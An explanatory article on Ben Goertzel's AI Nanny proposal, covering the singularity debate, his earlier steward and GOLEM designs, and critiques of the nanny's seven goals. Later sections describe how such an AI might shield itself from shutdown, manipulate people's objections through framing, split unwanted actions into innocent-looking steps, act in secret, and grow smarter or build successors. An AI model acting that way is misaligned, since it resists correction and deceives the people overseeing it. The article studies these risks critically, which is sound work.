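# The AI Nanny: Ben Goertzel's proposal to delay the singularity

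## The singularity debate that the proposal entered

The AI Nanny is AI researcher Ben Goertzel's name for an artificial intelligence that would block dangerous technologies and rival AIs. It would be somewhat smarter than people and linked to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold this power for about 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel wanted the delay to give humanity time to learn how to bring about superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, with good results.

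Goertzel set out the idea in a popular essay and then in an academic paper. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) appeared in H+ Magazine in August, and David Althaus (2011) posted a link to it on 17 August on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012) followed in the Journal of Consciousness Studies in January. He wrote both for readers already familiar with a small debate about what happens once machines can do the work of their own designers.

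### The intelligence explosion and what could stop it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can handle the full range of problems that humans can. Goertzel told Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, that AI research had spent most of its history on very specific problems such as planning and scheduling. An AGI would also be able to do AI research, and the singularity debate starts from that possibility.

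The statistician I. J. Good made the central argument in 1965. Good argued that a machine far surpassing the cleverest human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this process an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes Good's idea from a "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines take over the designing. Because faster machines finish the work sooner, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. These intervals add up to four years, so in theory speed would pass every limit within that time. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers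 sees no sign that human brains are near the physical limits.

The word "singularity" has covered several of these ideas. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book. Some people use it loosely for any technological change too fast to predict, while Chalmers reserves it for Good's intelligence explosion. Goertzel's essay moves between these two meanings. Its "full-on Singularity" is the arrival of vastly superhuman minds, but much of the danger he describes comes from accelerating technology in general, including synthetic biology and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the atomic scale), all of which the nanny would have to police.

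Chalmers wanted to put the argument in a form that would force sceptics to name the step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
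3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.

So superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries, provided that no "defeater" intervenes at any step.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain seems to be a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that blind evolution has already produced human-level intelligence. He supports the second by pointing out that people can usually improve on a method that works, whether that is a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution.

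The third premise restates Good's argument more strictly. If every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the margin by which the first AI+ exceeded its maker, the gains accumulate until the result counts as AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. If successive gains shrank from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence would level off little more than a fifth above its starting point. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks other obstacles are more likely to matter.

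Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are cases where someone able to create such systems does not want to, or where someone else uses legal, financial or military means to prevent it. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but finds it far from obvious that there will be any.

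In the abstract of his 2012 paper, Goertzel presents the nanny as one plausible way a motivational defeater could arise, with humanity deliberately building a mildly superhuman machine to hold back the explosion. Chalmers had allowed for something similar. He observed that an explosion might be inevitable if the first AI+ strongly valued creating greater AI+, but that if such a system arrived later, other AI+ might already be in control and block it. He also reported a reason to doubt that governments would intervene. Cadets and staff he spoke with at the US military academy at West Point agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

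A nanny with a 200-year term is an odd sort of defeater, however. It would break the third premise's timetable, which allows decades between AI+ and AI++, but would not stop AI++ from eventually arriving. In the paper's abstract, Goertzel also mentions a machine built to forestall the singularity "eternally". His essay of the previous year does not include this option, and in it he treats a permanent ban on new technology as undesirable.

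### The symposium

In *Introduction*, Uziel Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on a special issue during a party at the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference. As guest editor, Awret invited philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others to comment on Chalmers's article, and received enough commentaries to fill two issues.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted 26 contributions, from contributors who included nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. By his tally, about four contributions endorsed the singularity as likely, and another eleven, Goertzel's included, leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and seven fully sceptical. About twelve dealt mainly with whether a singularity would happen. Only three concentrated on how to handle one: Goertzel's, Robin Hanson's and Roman Yampolskiy's. Hanson, an economist,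 proposed binding AIs by legal contract, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote about confining an AI so that it cannot escape. Chalmers called Goertzel's idea worth serious consideration but doubted that anyone could finish a nanny before a rival built something smarter.

Chalmers had divided the possible safeguards into internal constraints, which shape an AI's own structure and above all its values, and external constraints, which govern its relations with people, for instance by confining it to a virtual world. Awret had some trouble placing Goertzel's paper in this scheme, discussing it under the internal heading but adding that Goertzel wanted AI constrained "both internally and externally". The second description fits better, because the nanny's built-in goals would constrain it internally, while the nanny itself would be an external constraint on every other AI project.

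### The answers Goertzel rejected

In 2011, according to the second part of Dambrot's interview, Goertzel ran the AI company Novamente, led OpenCog, an open-source project to create AGI, and chaired Humanity+, an organisation for transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. He also advised the Singularity Institute, the research group that promoted the best-known rival to his plan. He hoped that copies of himself would one day merge with far more powerful minds, and he complained in the 2011 essay that he wanted the singularity "yesterday". Although he disliked the idea of delay, he came to propose it largely by ruling out the answers other futurists had given.

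The most restrictive answer was relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up dangerous technologies. Its best-known advocate was Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he worried most about self-replication, because an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot that can copy itself may spread beyond control. Goertzel groups Joy with the environmentalist Bill McKibben and describes them as believing that technology has gone far enough and that humans face obsolescence or destruction if it goes much further. He objects that they say too little about how to put a halt into practice. He also argues that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see this as an opportunity rather than follow its example.

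Goertzel's summary oversimplifies both men's views. Joy asked for limits on technologies that are too dangerous. Kurzweil, who debated him in public and in private, reported that they agreed technology should progress but disagreed about how narrowly to target the limits. McKibben's worry was also less about extinction than Goertzel suggests. In his 2003 book *Enough*, he warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could strip human life of meaning. *Enough Already*, a hostile review in Reason, quotes him calling them "anti-choice" technologies that would take freedom from every later generation.

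Joy pointed to precedents in the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions and in the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He proposed inspections modelled on the biological weapons regime, covering cyberspace as well as laboratories, with new protection for trade secrets and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations. But he had no answer to Goertzel's objection about rivals. Joy himself called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk, and he conceded that the new technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses, which makes the treaties he cites weak precedents.

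The objection was common by 2011. In the Singularity Institute paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. An earlier transhumanist reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and argued that coercive enforcement would turn it into a dystopia. The dystopia charge is awkward for Goertzel because his AI nanny would rely on coercive enforcement.

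Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up a few specific applications but keeping the fields. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) suggests, for example, that nanotechnologists agree not to build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment, and that replicating devices have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them. He argued that banning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

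Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce even selective relinquishment. Regulators have not kept pace with technology, he wrote, while the money, education and intelligence needed to cause great destruction keep falling. He concluded that selective relinquishment would probably need an AI Nanny to police it. He acknowledged that Kurzweil saw where to draw the line as the hardest issue, but left out that Kurzweil wanted relinquishment combined with regulatory oversight, technical defences resembling an immune system, and computer-assisted police surveillance. Both men therefore thought machines would have to help with surveillance, but they disagreed over whether humans could stay in charge of it.

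Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep pace with threats. Defences against viruses had evolved alongside them, and he estimated that the damage was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers. This is weak evidence about pathogens, because a society can absorb many small losses but may not survive one very large one. Kurzweil recognised this difficulty and answered that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat, a prediction about human institutions that Goertzel did not believe.

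Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute proposed going straight to superintelligence by building what he called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humans as it grows. Yudkowsky and colleagues explain the hope that its goals would stay good with a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he does not now want people to die. An AI that truly preferred to be friendly would likewise refuse to make itself unfriendly, if it could foresee the effects of its changes.

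Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that such an AI should work out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agree. He gives the example of a man who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his words without helping him.

Goertzel agreed that a working Friendly AI would be the best outcome. He rejected it as a plan because nobody knew how to build one and it seemed to need "astounding breakthroughs" in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI might come from a series of moderate ones. In that case, dangerous AI would arrive before the safe kind. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute supported part of this argument when they described their own research programme as still at an early stage, where it had produced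 toy models.

But the two men disagreed about what would be hard. Goertzel thought it very hard to keep an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky in 2004 called that problem "relatively straightforward" in theory, and thought the hard part was choosing goals that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. A nanny forbidden to rewrite itself would avoid much of the difficulty Goertzel saw, but somebody would still have to state its goals correctly.

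According to Goertzel, his friend and fellow AI researcher Hugo de Garis believes that AI will almost inevitably supersede humanity and urges people to see this as desirable. De Garis contrasts "Terrans," who put human survival first, with "Cosmists," who ask why anyone should regret giving way to minds that are more intelligent and perhaps more loving. He argues that merging with machines would not help for long, because a grain of sand could in principle compute more than the whole human race, so the human part of any hybrid would soon cease to matter.

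De Garis's own writing is much less calm. In *The Artilect War*, he predicts that the question of whether to build such minds will bitterly divide humanity and dominate global politics later this century. In another essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he expects a war with billions of dead and describes himself as both Cosmist and Terran. Goertzel mentions neither the war nor the divided loyalty. He answers that nobody can count on getting what the Cosmists want, because an accident that wiped out humanity might leave greater minds behind or might destroy all life and intelligence on Earth. He does not argue that the Cosmist preference itself is mistaken.

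## Goertzel's ideas about guarding the transition, 2002 to 2010

Goertzel first described a machine guardian over humanity in 2004, but it was then his second choice. His earlier writing was about how to give an AGI good values, and he did not expect people to control one for long.

### Values that might survive

In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) asked which values would last in an AGI that keeps rewriting its own code to become more intelligent. He doubted that programmers could make such a system moral by writing rules into it, since it might delete the rules or reinterpret their wording. He also objected to Yudkowsky's plan to make friendliness to humans the system's highest goal and rely on the system to preserve it, because he thought the goal was too concrete to last. In his theory of mind, abstract concepts sit at the top and control more specific ones, so a self-modifying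 machine with a specific goal at the top would probably not keep it there.

Goertzel proposed building in abstract values and teaching the rest. Novamente, the AGI system he was developing, had a component that worked roughly like the brain's pleasure signals. Programmers could make this component respond whenever the system created new patterns, because software can measure that. Human happiness would have to be taught, since a young system would have no concept of it. Teachers would raise the system's pleasure directly when it was with happy people, so that it learned to value them. Goertzel did not guarantee that this would work, because an AGI 10,000 times smarter than humans might still discard everything it had learned.

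### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Two years later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) compared this kind of AI with a guardian. He used "transcension" to mean any fundamental change that technology brings to life and mind, and a singularity is a rapid transcension. He saw two strong options, "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The AI Buddha would modify itself repeatedly until it was vastly superintelligent. The AI Big Brother would aim for stability. It would rule humanity, keep the peace and prevent anyone from creating dangerously advanced technology.

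The AI Buddha would follow Goertzel's principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, which was to maximise happiness, growth and choice. He worried that an AI pursuing happiness alone might fill the universe with a single wave of pleasure and leave no minds in it, so he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. But an AI that valued only happiness and growth might decide that the matter in human bodies would serve those goals better in another form. With choice added, the AI would also have to consider people's wish to go on existing.

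This protection was limited, because the AI would weigh choice against the other two values. If two beings wanted incompatible things, it would favor the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth, which could easily mean favoring superhuman minds over humans. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as before.

### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel arrived at the guardian by ruling out the alternatives, as he would again in 2011. He thought technology might eventually make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth. Most people would not renounce technologies they enjoyed, and he did not believe education could remove violence from human nature. Changing genes or brains might, but many people would refuse. Technical safeguards would have to cover every dangerous technology, which he thought would require worldwide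 surveillance. Hackers and terrorists might find ways around even a police state, unless the people in charge had far more advanced technology than everyone else.

He suspected that only an AGI could make such a system work. He preferred to call it a "Singularity Steward", because it would need to control only actions that threatened humanity's survival. It would be smarter than humans in at least some ways, and would keep human life roughly as it was while reducing disease and hunger. It would search surveillance data for people plotting against the established order or thinking along lines that might lead to dangerous technologies.

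Goertzel also imagined the steward working with human scientists to scan brains around the world and prevent thoughts about building self-modifying AI. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of AGI researchers determined to launch a singularity. These powers are hard to reconcile with his assurance that a steward would not need to control thought as in Orwell's *1984*.

Goertzel thought the steward would be much easier to engineer than an AI that would take humanity through the Transcension, because the steward would not try to make itself more intelligent except in response to an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. It could also depend on humans for its survival.

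Yudkowsky had earlier described a similar guardian, the "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for the human world and stop people from harming one another. A commenter on Althaus's 2011 LessWrong post noticed that the Sysop resembled the AI Nanny.

Selected scientists would work with the steward, under its protection, to study the riskier technologies slowly. Goertzel called this approach Cautious Developmentalism. The steward's hard-wired code would permit a move towards the Transcension only if the steward and the vast majority of humans both agreed. In the meantime, people might live free from want in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, and direct their ambitions towards mathematics, music and art.

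Goertzel saw politics as the main problem with this idea, because a power bloc would probably build the steward to serve its own interests. He thought a good steward could come from a small group with positive ethical goals, such as an international team of scientists or a group within the United Nations or a national government. The alternative was to make the world's political culture more rational first.

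Goertzel turned to the "global brain", the idea that computer networks might join people and AIs into a distributed mind, which he called a "mindplex". An AGI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into new ideas and feed those ideas back to people, whose responses would enter the next round. If this system also served as the steward, all of humanity would contribute to its thinking, and Goertzel hoped that it would help create the rational institutions that humans had failed to create alone. He wrote that building it would take a group with a great deal of money, a talent for coordination and good intentions, so the plan still depended on trustworthy builders.

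Goertzel considered the AI Buddha riskier than Big Brother, but he tentatively preferred it because Big Brother clashed with his values of growth, choice and happiness. He conceded that Big Brother might be the best option if nobody could confidently work out soon enough what repeated self-improvement would do to an AGI.

His practical plan was to put off the decision until researchers had experimented with AI below human level and explained their findings to the public. If self-modifying AGI then looked too dangerous, for instance because such systems tended to become megalomaniac, the researchers would build a steward. Otherwise they would build AGIs as fast as possible and teach them ethics. He wanted a broad group of people to choose the ethical principles, but left open how they would do it.

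### GOLEM and the problem of fixed goals

This plan depended on learning whether an AI's goals would last. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), Goertzel described the danger of "goal drift", in which an AI that revises its code gradually and unintentionally acquires different goals. He said he had not solved the problem. In March 2010 he sketched a possible solution in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The solution has almost the same parts as the design he called GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture).

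The design separates the part that judges success from the parts that improve themselves. It works as follows:

1. A database stores the system's past states and actions, along with information about its environment.
2. A "Predictor" estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each possible future. A hard-wired "Tester" checks candidate Predictors by measuring how well they would have forecast the events in the database.
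3. A "Goal Evaluator", which sits outside the self-improving system, scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal.
4. A "Searcher" looks for new programs. A fixed "Metaprogram" chooses the one with the highest expected score, and that program then governs the system's actions.
5. The Metaprogram also uses the Searcher to find better Predictors and better Searchers, so the system can become more intelligent.

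The expected score is the sum of each possible future's score multiplied by its probability. Suppose one program has a 60 per cent chance of producing a future worth 10 points, and another has a 90 per cent chance of producing one worth 7, with both scoring zero otherwise. Their expected scores are 6 and 6.3, so the Metaprogram chooses the second.

Goertzel made preserving this architecture part of the goal. A program likely to disable or alter the Goal Evaluator would therefore get a low score, and the Metaprogram would not choose it. He called a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and conjectured that this one could be steadfast even while becoming far more intelligent. The post's title comes from a Chinese friend's remark that such a machine needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals.

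Goertzel thought he could probably prove the conjecture by assuming that the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody interfered with the hardware. He put the proof aside partway through. But his assumptions do not rule out mistaken predictions. If the Predictor failed to foresee that a new program would damage the Goal Evaluator, the program could still receive a high score. Testing against past events would offer little protection from a kind of accident that had never happened.

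The design helps explain why Goertzel treated fixed goals as an engineering problem. He concluded that preserving a formally defined goal was "probably not that hard" if designers placed fairly limited restrictions on self-modification. An AI Nanny with a strong inhibition against changing its goals would be even more restricted.

Goertzel thought the harder problem was updating a goal as the world changed while keeping to its original spirit. A second evaluator could supervise the first, but it would need a supervisor too, and the chain would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or fixed code. This view was closer to Yudkowsky's than Goertzel's 2011 essay suggests, since Yudkowsky also thought the content of the goals was the harder part.

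GOLEM remained a theoretical design. In *GOLEM* (2014), Goertzel argued informally that the design might preserve its goals. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he distinguished a fixed version, whose central parts never change, from an adaptive version in which everything can change. The fixed version seemed easier to prove safe, but he found it peculiar to constrain an advanced mind permanently with requirements set by much less advanced ones. He was still proposing ways to keep a self-modifying AI's goals stable in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024).

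### The "Scary Idea"

By October 2010, Goertzel was arguing openly with supporters of the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and where he had held the title of director of research. People influenced by the institute's ideas were writing to say they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everyone. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

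Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or nearly so, would very probably end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he put one together. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Human values are fragile, so a machine with values only roughly like ours might soon lose all respect for them. Once AGI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop. Unless its builders had proved it friendly beforehand, the result would probably have no place for humans.

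Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought a sudden leap in intelligence was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly matched a highly intelligent human. He had no strong sense of how likely such a leap was to turn out well if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it was. He suspected the odds depended on features of the AGI that researchers would identify over the following years and decades by experimenting with early systems.

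Goertzel also considered human values robust, because they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. This is weak evidence about machines, since everyone who held those values had the same biology. He had made the same point in 2002, when he argued that if human cultures with a common biology differ so much in their morals, an AGI built on other principles would differ too.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the current understanding of physics, which may change, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He considered GOLEM closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had published, but it would need too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

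He was more worried that malicious people would use early AGIs for mass destruction. He suspected that unaided human minds could not manage the dangers of new technology, and that humanity's best hope was to build AGIs that could help, partly by restraining malicious people. As in 2004, he wanted to begin with experiments, this time on artificial toddlers, robot maids and other early systems. Humanity could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and technology.

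### From steward to nanny

The old and new names appeared together in April 2011 in *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (Goertzel, 2011), an interview with the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Goertzel asked him about an "AGI Nanny" or "Singularity Steward" of roughly human-level intelligence, which could be quasi-permanent or temporary. Omohundro agreed that the world would need something like an immune system against dangerous technology. But he preferred many different systems that kept one another in check, because mistakes in the design of a single ruling AI might quickly become irreversible.

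In the essay he published that August, Goertzel made the guardian explicitly temporary. The nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years, whereas the steward of 2004 could wait indefinitely for the vast majority of humans to approve a Transcension. The nanny's goals included a general inhibition against doing things that a strong majority would oppose, but no vote on the handover.

The nanny would also depend less on people than the steward Goertzel had imagined, which relied on humans to survive. It would control a large force of robots and have connections to the factories that make them. The 2011 essay does not mention brain scanning, and it drops the mindplex, although one of the first readers to comment on the IEET's copy suggested using the online global brain as the nanny.

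Goertzel's preference changed the most. He now wrote that he had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards the view that a guardian might be the best solution. In 2004 he had accepted that Big Brother might be the best option if researchers didn't develop a theory of self-improving AI they were confident in soon enough, and in 2011 he judged that nobody had any idea how to build a Friendly AI. But he reported no results from the experiments he had wanted researchers to carry out before making the choice.

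## What the AI Nanny would be and do

In the 2011 essay, the AI Nanny would use its intelligence, surveillance links and robots to pursue seven explicit goals. It would choose the actions it judged would serve those goals best. Goertzel picked the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

Goertzel meant his description as a simplified picture of a broad class of systems. He expected a real nanny to have many other properties and perhaps to lack some he listed. In a comment on Althaus's LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov criticized this looseness, calling the proposal so amorphous that many AGI projects could use it as cover without changing their work. The seven goals are specific enough to examine, though, and another commenter, jimrandomh, found problems in several of them.

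### How much more intelligent than people

Goertzel calls the nanny "mildly superhuman", but he writes that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. That would be a much larger gap than the one between a very gifted person and other people. Humans decide whether apes keep their forests, and apes can't follow the reasoning.

On Chalmers's scale, the nanny would be an AI+ but not an AI++, whose lead over humans he compares to the lead humans have over mice. (Awret makes the gap wider, comparing it to the one between humans and ants.) Chalmers also imagines a being in between that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He guesses that it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Nobody has a unit for measuring such gaps, so the comparisons give only a rough order, with the nanny below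 Chalmers's imagined being and further below AI++.

Goertzel also describes the gap between the nanny's intelligence and people's differently depending on the topic. He writes of a "slightly superhuman" AGI when discussing whether anyone could build a nanny. When explaining how it would notice somebody building a smarter machine, he calls it "significantly smarter than people" and compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. A larger gap would make the nanny better at policing but harder to build. It would also make it harder for people to check what the nanny was doing, which matters because two of its goals depend on human judgement.

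Intelligence is a poor guide to how powerful such a machine would be. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling AGI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out that a machine that merely thought twice as fast as a person would beat that person at any intellectual task with a time limit. An AGI might also copy itself, and the copies might coordinate better than people can. Most of the nanny's power would come from the systems Goertzel wanted to connect to it.

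### Surveillance and robots

The nanny would use surveillance systems online and in the physical world. Goertzel did not think the technology would be an obstacle, because it was already advancing fast for more ordinary reasons. He cited David Brin's *The Transparent Society* for the argument that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. Brin's idea gives Goertzel's proposal only partial support. Sotala and Yampolskiy group it with "sousveillance", in which private individuals watch the authorities, but Goertzel's list of features gives people no way to watch the nanny.

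The same survey classes the nanny as a proposal for international mass surveillance and describes a more limited alternative from Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. He suggested that machines could inspect compliance with treaties between nations. They might have unlimited access to a country's secrets but could report only violations of the treaty. The nanny would have no such restriction and would also act on what it saw.

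Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the philosopher Mark Walker's argument that people will sabotage a surveillance system that violates their privacy too much. If people sabotaged the nanny, it would have to respond, perhaps by watching them more closely, which could provoke more sabotage.

Goertzel gives the nanny a "massive contingent" of robots, including service robots and teacher robots. It would also be connected to self-driving cars, the automation systems in homes and other buildings, and robot factories, so it could presumably make more robots. The robots would let it supply people with goods as well as enforce its decisions. Oscar Cunningham, another commenter on Althaus's post, observed that anyone with all this equipment would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good. This seems right for tasks such as growing food and building houses, so the case for a machine far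 above human level rests mainly on the need for policing.

### Seven goals without a ranking

The nanny would have an explicit set of goals and an action selection system, which would choose the actions it rationally calculated would best achieve those goals. Goertzel had in mind architectures like his own OpenCog, in which designers state the goals openly. He expected AGI of this kind to arrive before AGI that imitates the human brain.

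He phrases three of the goals as strong inhibitions. The nanny should avoid:

- modifying its preprogrammed goals
- rapidly modifying its general intelligence
- doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance

The other four are mandates. The nanny should:

- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death, and scarcity of commonly useful resources such as food, water, housing and computers
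- stop anyone from developing technologies that could keep it from achieving its other goals
- be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals

Goertzel does not rank or weight the goals, although a system that calculates the best action needs a way to weigh them against each other. Suppose the only way to stop an epidemic is a quarantine that a strong majority would oppose. If the nanny's inhibition against such actions is absolute, it must let the epidemic spread. If the inhibition is only a large penalty in its calculations, the nanny can overrule the majority whenever it calculates that the benefit is large enough. Goertzel calls the inhibition "strong", which suggests the second reading because an absolute rule has no degrees, but people would then be relying on a penalty whose size the programmers chose.

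### Limits on changing itself

The AI Nanny would be inhibited from modifying its goals because it might otherwise drop the handover or its concern for human health. A reader who commented on the IEET's copy of Goertzel's essay called the idea an oxymoron, arguing that real intelligence requires free thought. This objection is weak because the inhibition would restrict only what the nanny did to its goals. The nanny could still think about anything, and could understand a good argument for a different goal without adopting that goal.

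Replying to Althaus, jimrandomh raised a more serious problem. Even if the nanny never edits its goals, their meaning can drift as the world changes and as the nanny revises the definitions it uses to make sense of the world. Over two centuries, the same text could come to have very different effects. Goertzel hoped to make many copies of himself, for instance, and such copies would make it less clear what the goal of ending "involuntary human death" requires. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Robin Hanson's suggestion that people who run as software might come to accept deletion as long as another copy of them remained. The nanny would have to decide whether deleting one copy counts as a death, and whether a person with a thousand copies counts a thousand times towards a strong majority. Goertzel had recognised this difficulty in his work on GOLEM, where he thought it harder to update a goal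 in its original spirit than to preserve it.

The inhibition against rapidly modifying its general intelligence would stop the nanny from starting an intelligence explosion of its own. Goertzel accepted that the nanny would be unable to make itself dramatically more intelligent, and regarded this as a temporary drawback. But the word "rapidly" allows slow growth, and he does not say how slow. If intelligence could be put on a scale, growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply it about sevenfold over 200 years.

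The nanny's other goals would push it to become smarter. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an argument by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal, and they add that systems that reason this way will also try to improve themselves. A nanny that wanted to abolish disease could probably do so faster if it were smarter. The inhibition would have to withstand that pressure for the nanny's whole term.

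It also leaves a gap, because the nanny could build a separate machine instead of changing itself. A commenter called MinibearRex, also replying to Althaus, argued that a machine smarter than a human could presumably write another that was smarter than itself. The mandate to block threatening technologies might prevent this, but if the nanny expected the new machine to share its goals, it might consider the machine a help rather than a threat.

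In the same discussion, jimrandomh thought that temporarily holding an AI below superintelligence was probably a good safeguard. He wanted to do so for a shorter period, as a step in development and testing, and doubted that it would make an AI safe enough to control the world.

### Protecting people and providing for them

Under its mandate on disease, death and scarcity, the nanny would provide for people as well as guard them. This also makes the delay easier to accept. Goertzel tells impatient readers that if the nanny is working well, they will not die while they wait and will be having "a pretty good time". Since the goal covers only involuntary death, people who wanted to die apparently could.

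Success here would make other parts of the job harder. If people stopped dying and kept having children, the population would grow, and the nanny would have to supply more and more people. Goertzel's list of things that should no longer be scarce also includes computers. If anyone could have as much computing power as they wanted, many more people could try to build a rival AI in secret.

Under Goertzel's mandate, the nanny must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. An engineered virus would qualify because it would cause disease and involuntary death. The mandate also seems to cover methods of hiding from surveillance and devices for switching the nanny off, since it could not pursue its goals while off. This wording would therefore protect the nanny from anyone trying to stop it, including people with good reasons.

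The nanny would also need to know which AI research was dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Goertzel and Joel Pitt, in a 2012 paper, saw no clear division between AGI and "narrow" AI, which handles only particular tasks, and noted that attempts to establish criteria had failed. Goertzel and Pitt gave this as a reason governments were unlikely to regulate AGI. A nanny would understand the technology much better than a government regulator, but it would still have to draw a line. It would ban a great deal of useful software if it drew the line early, and might miss a project that was about to overtake it if it drew the line late.

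The easier AGI projects are to hide, the more closely the nanny would have to watch people. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several writers who think AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, which need substantial infrastructure. But they also observe that advanced research tends to need large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. If AGI research does need such investments, the nanny could begin by watching a fairly small number of well-funded laboratories. It would need to watch more people as the cost of the research fell, and its own mandate to make computers plentiful would help lower that cost.

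### What people could stop or correct

The majority clause is the closest thing to a democratic check on the nanny. It depends on how people would react if they knew about an action in advance, so the nanny could act in secret and without a vote as long as it predicted that no strong majority would object. A majority could only block actions, since the nanny is not obliged to do what most people want. The clause also does not protect minorities from actions that most people would accept.

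Commenting on Althaus's post, jimrandomh argued that this clause hides complexity and could lead to disastrous error. He said that whether people object to an action depends less on the action than on how it is presented, and on subtle factors that the AI could manipulate. People might oppose "closing a medical laboratory" but support "preventing an outbreak", even when both phrases describe the same event. The nanny would both choose the description and predict the response.

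He also saw loopholes. Some actions might be too complex for people to understand, leaving them nothing definite to object to. The nanny could also divide an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces. If it wanted to end a line of research that most people supported, it could delay a permit, send a shipment of equipment elsewhere and offer the chief scientist a better job in another city. Nobody would much mind any one of these steps. jimrandomh also thought it quite likely that most people would come to trust the AI and stop objecting to anything.

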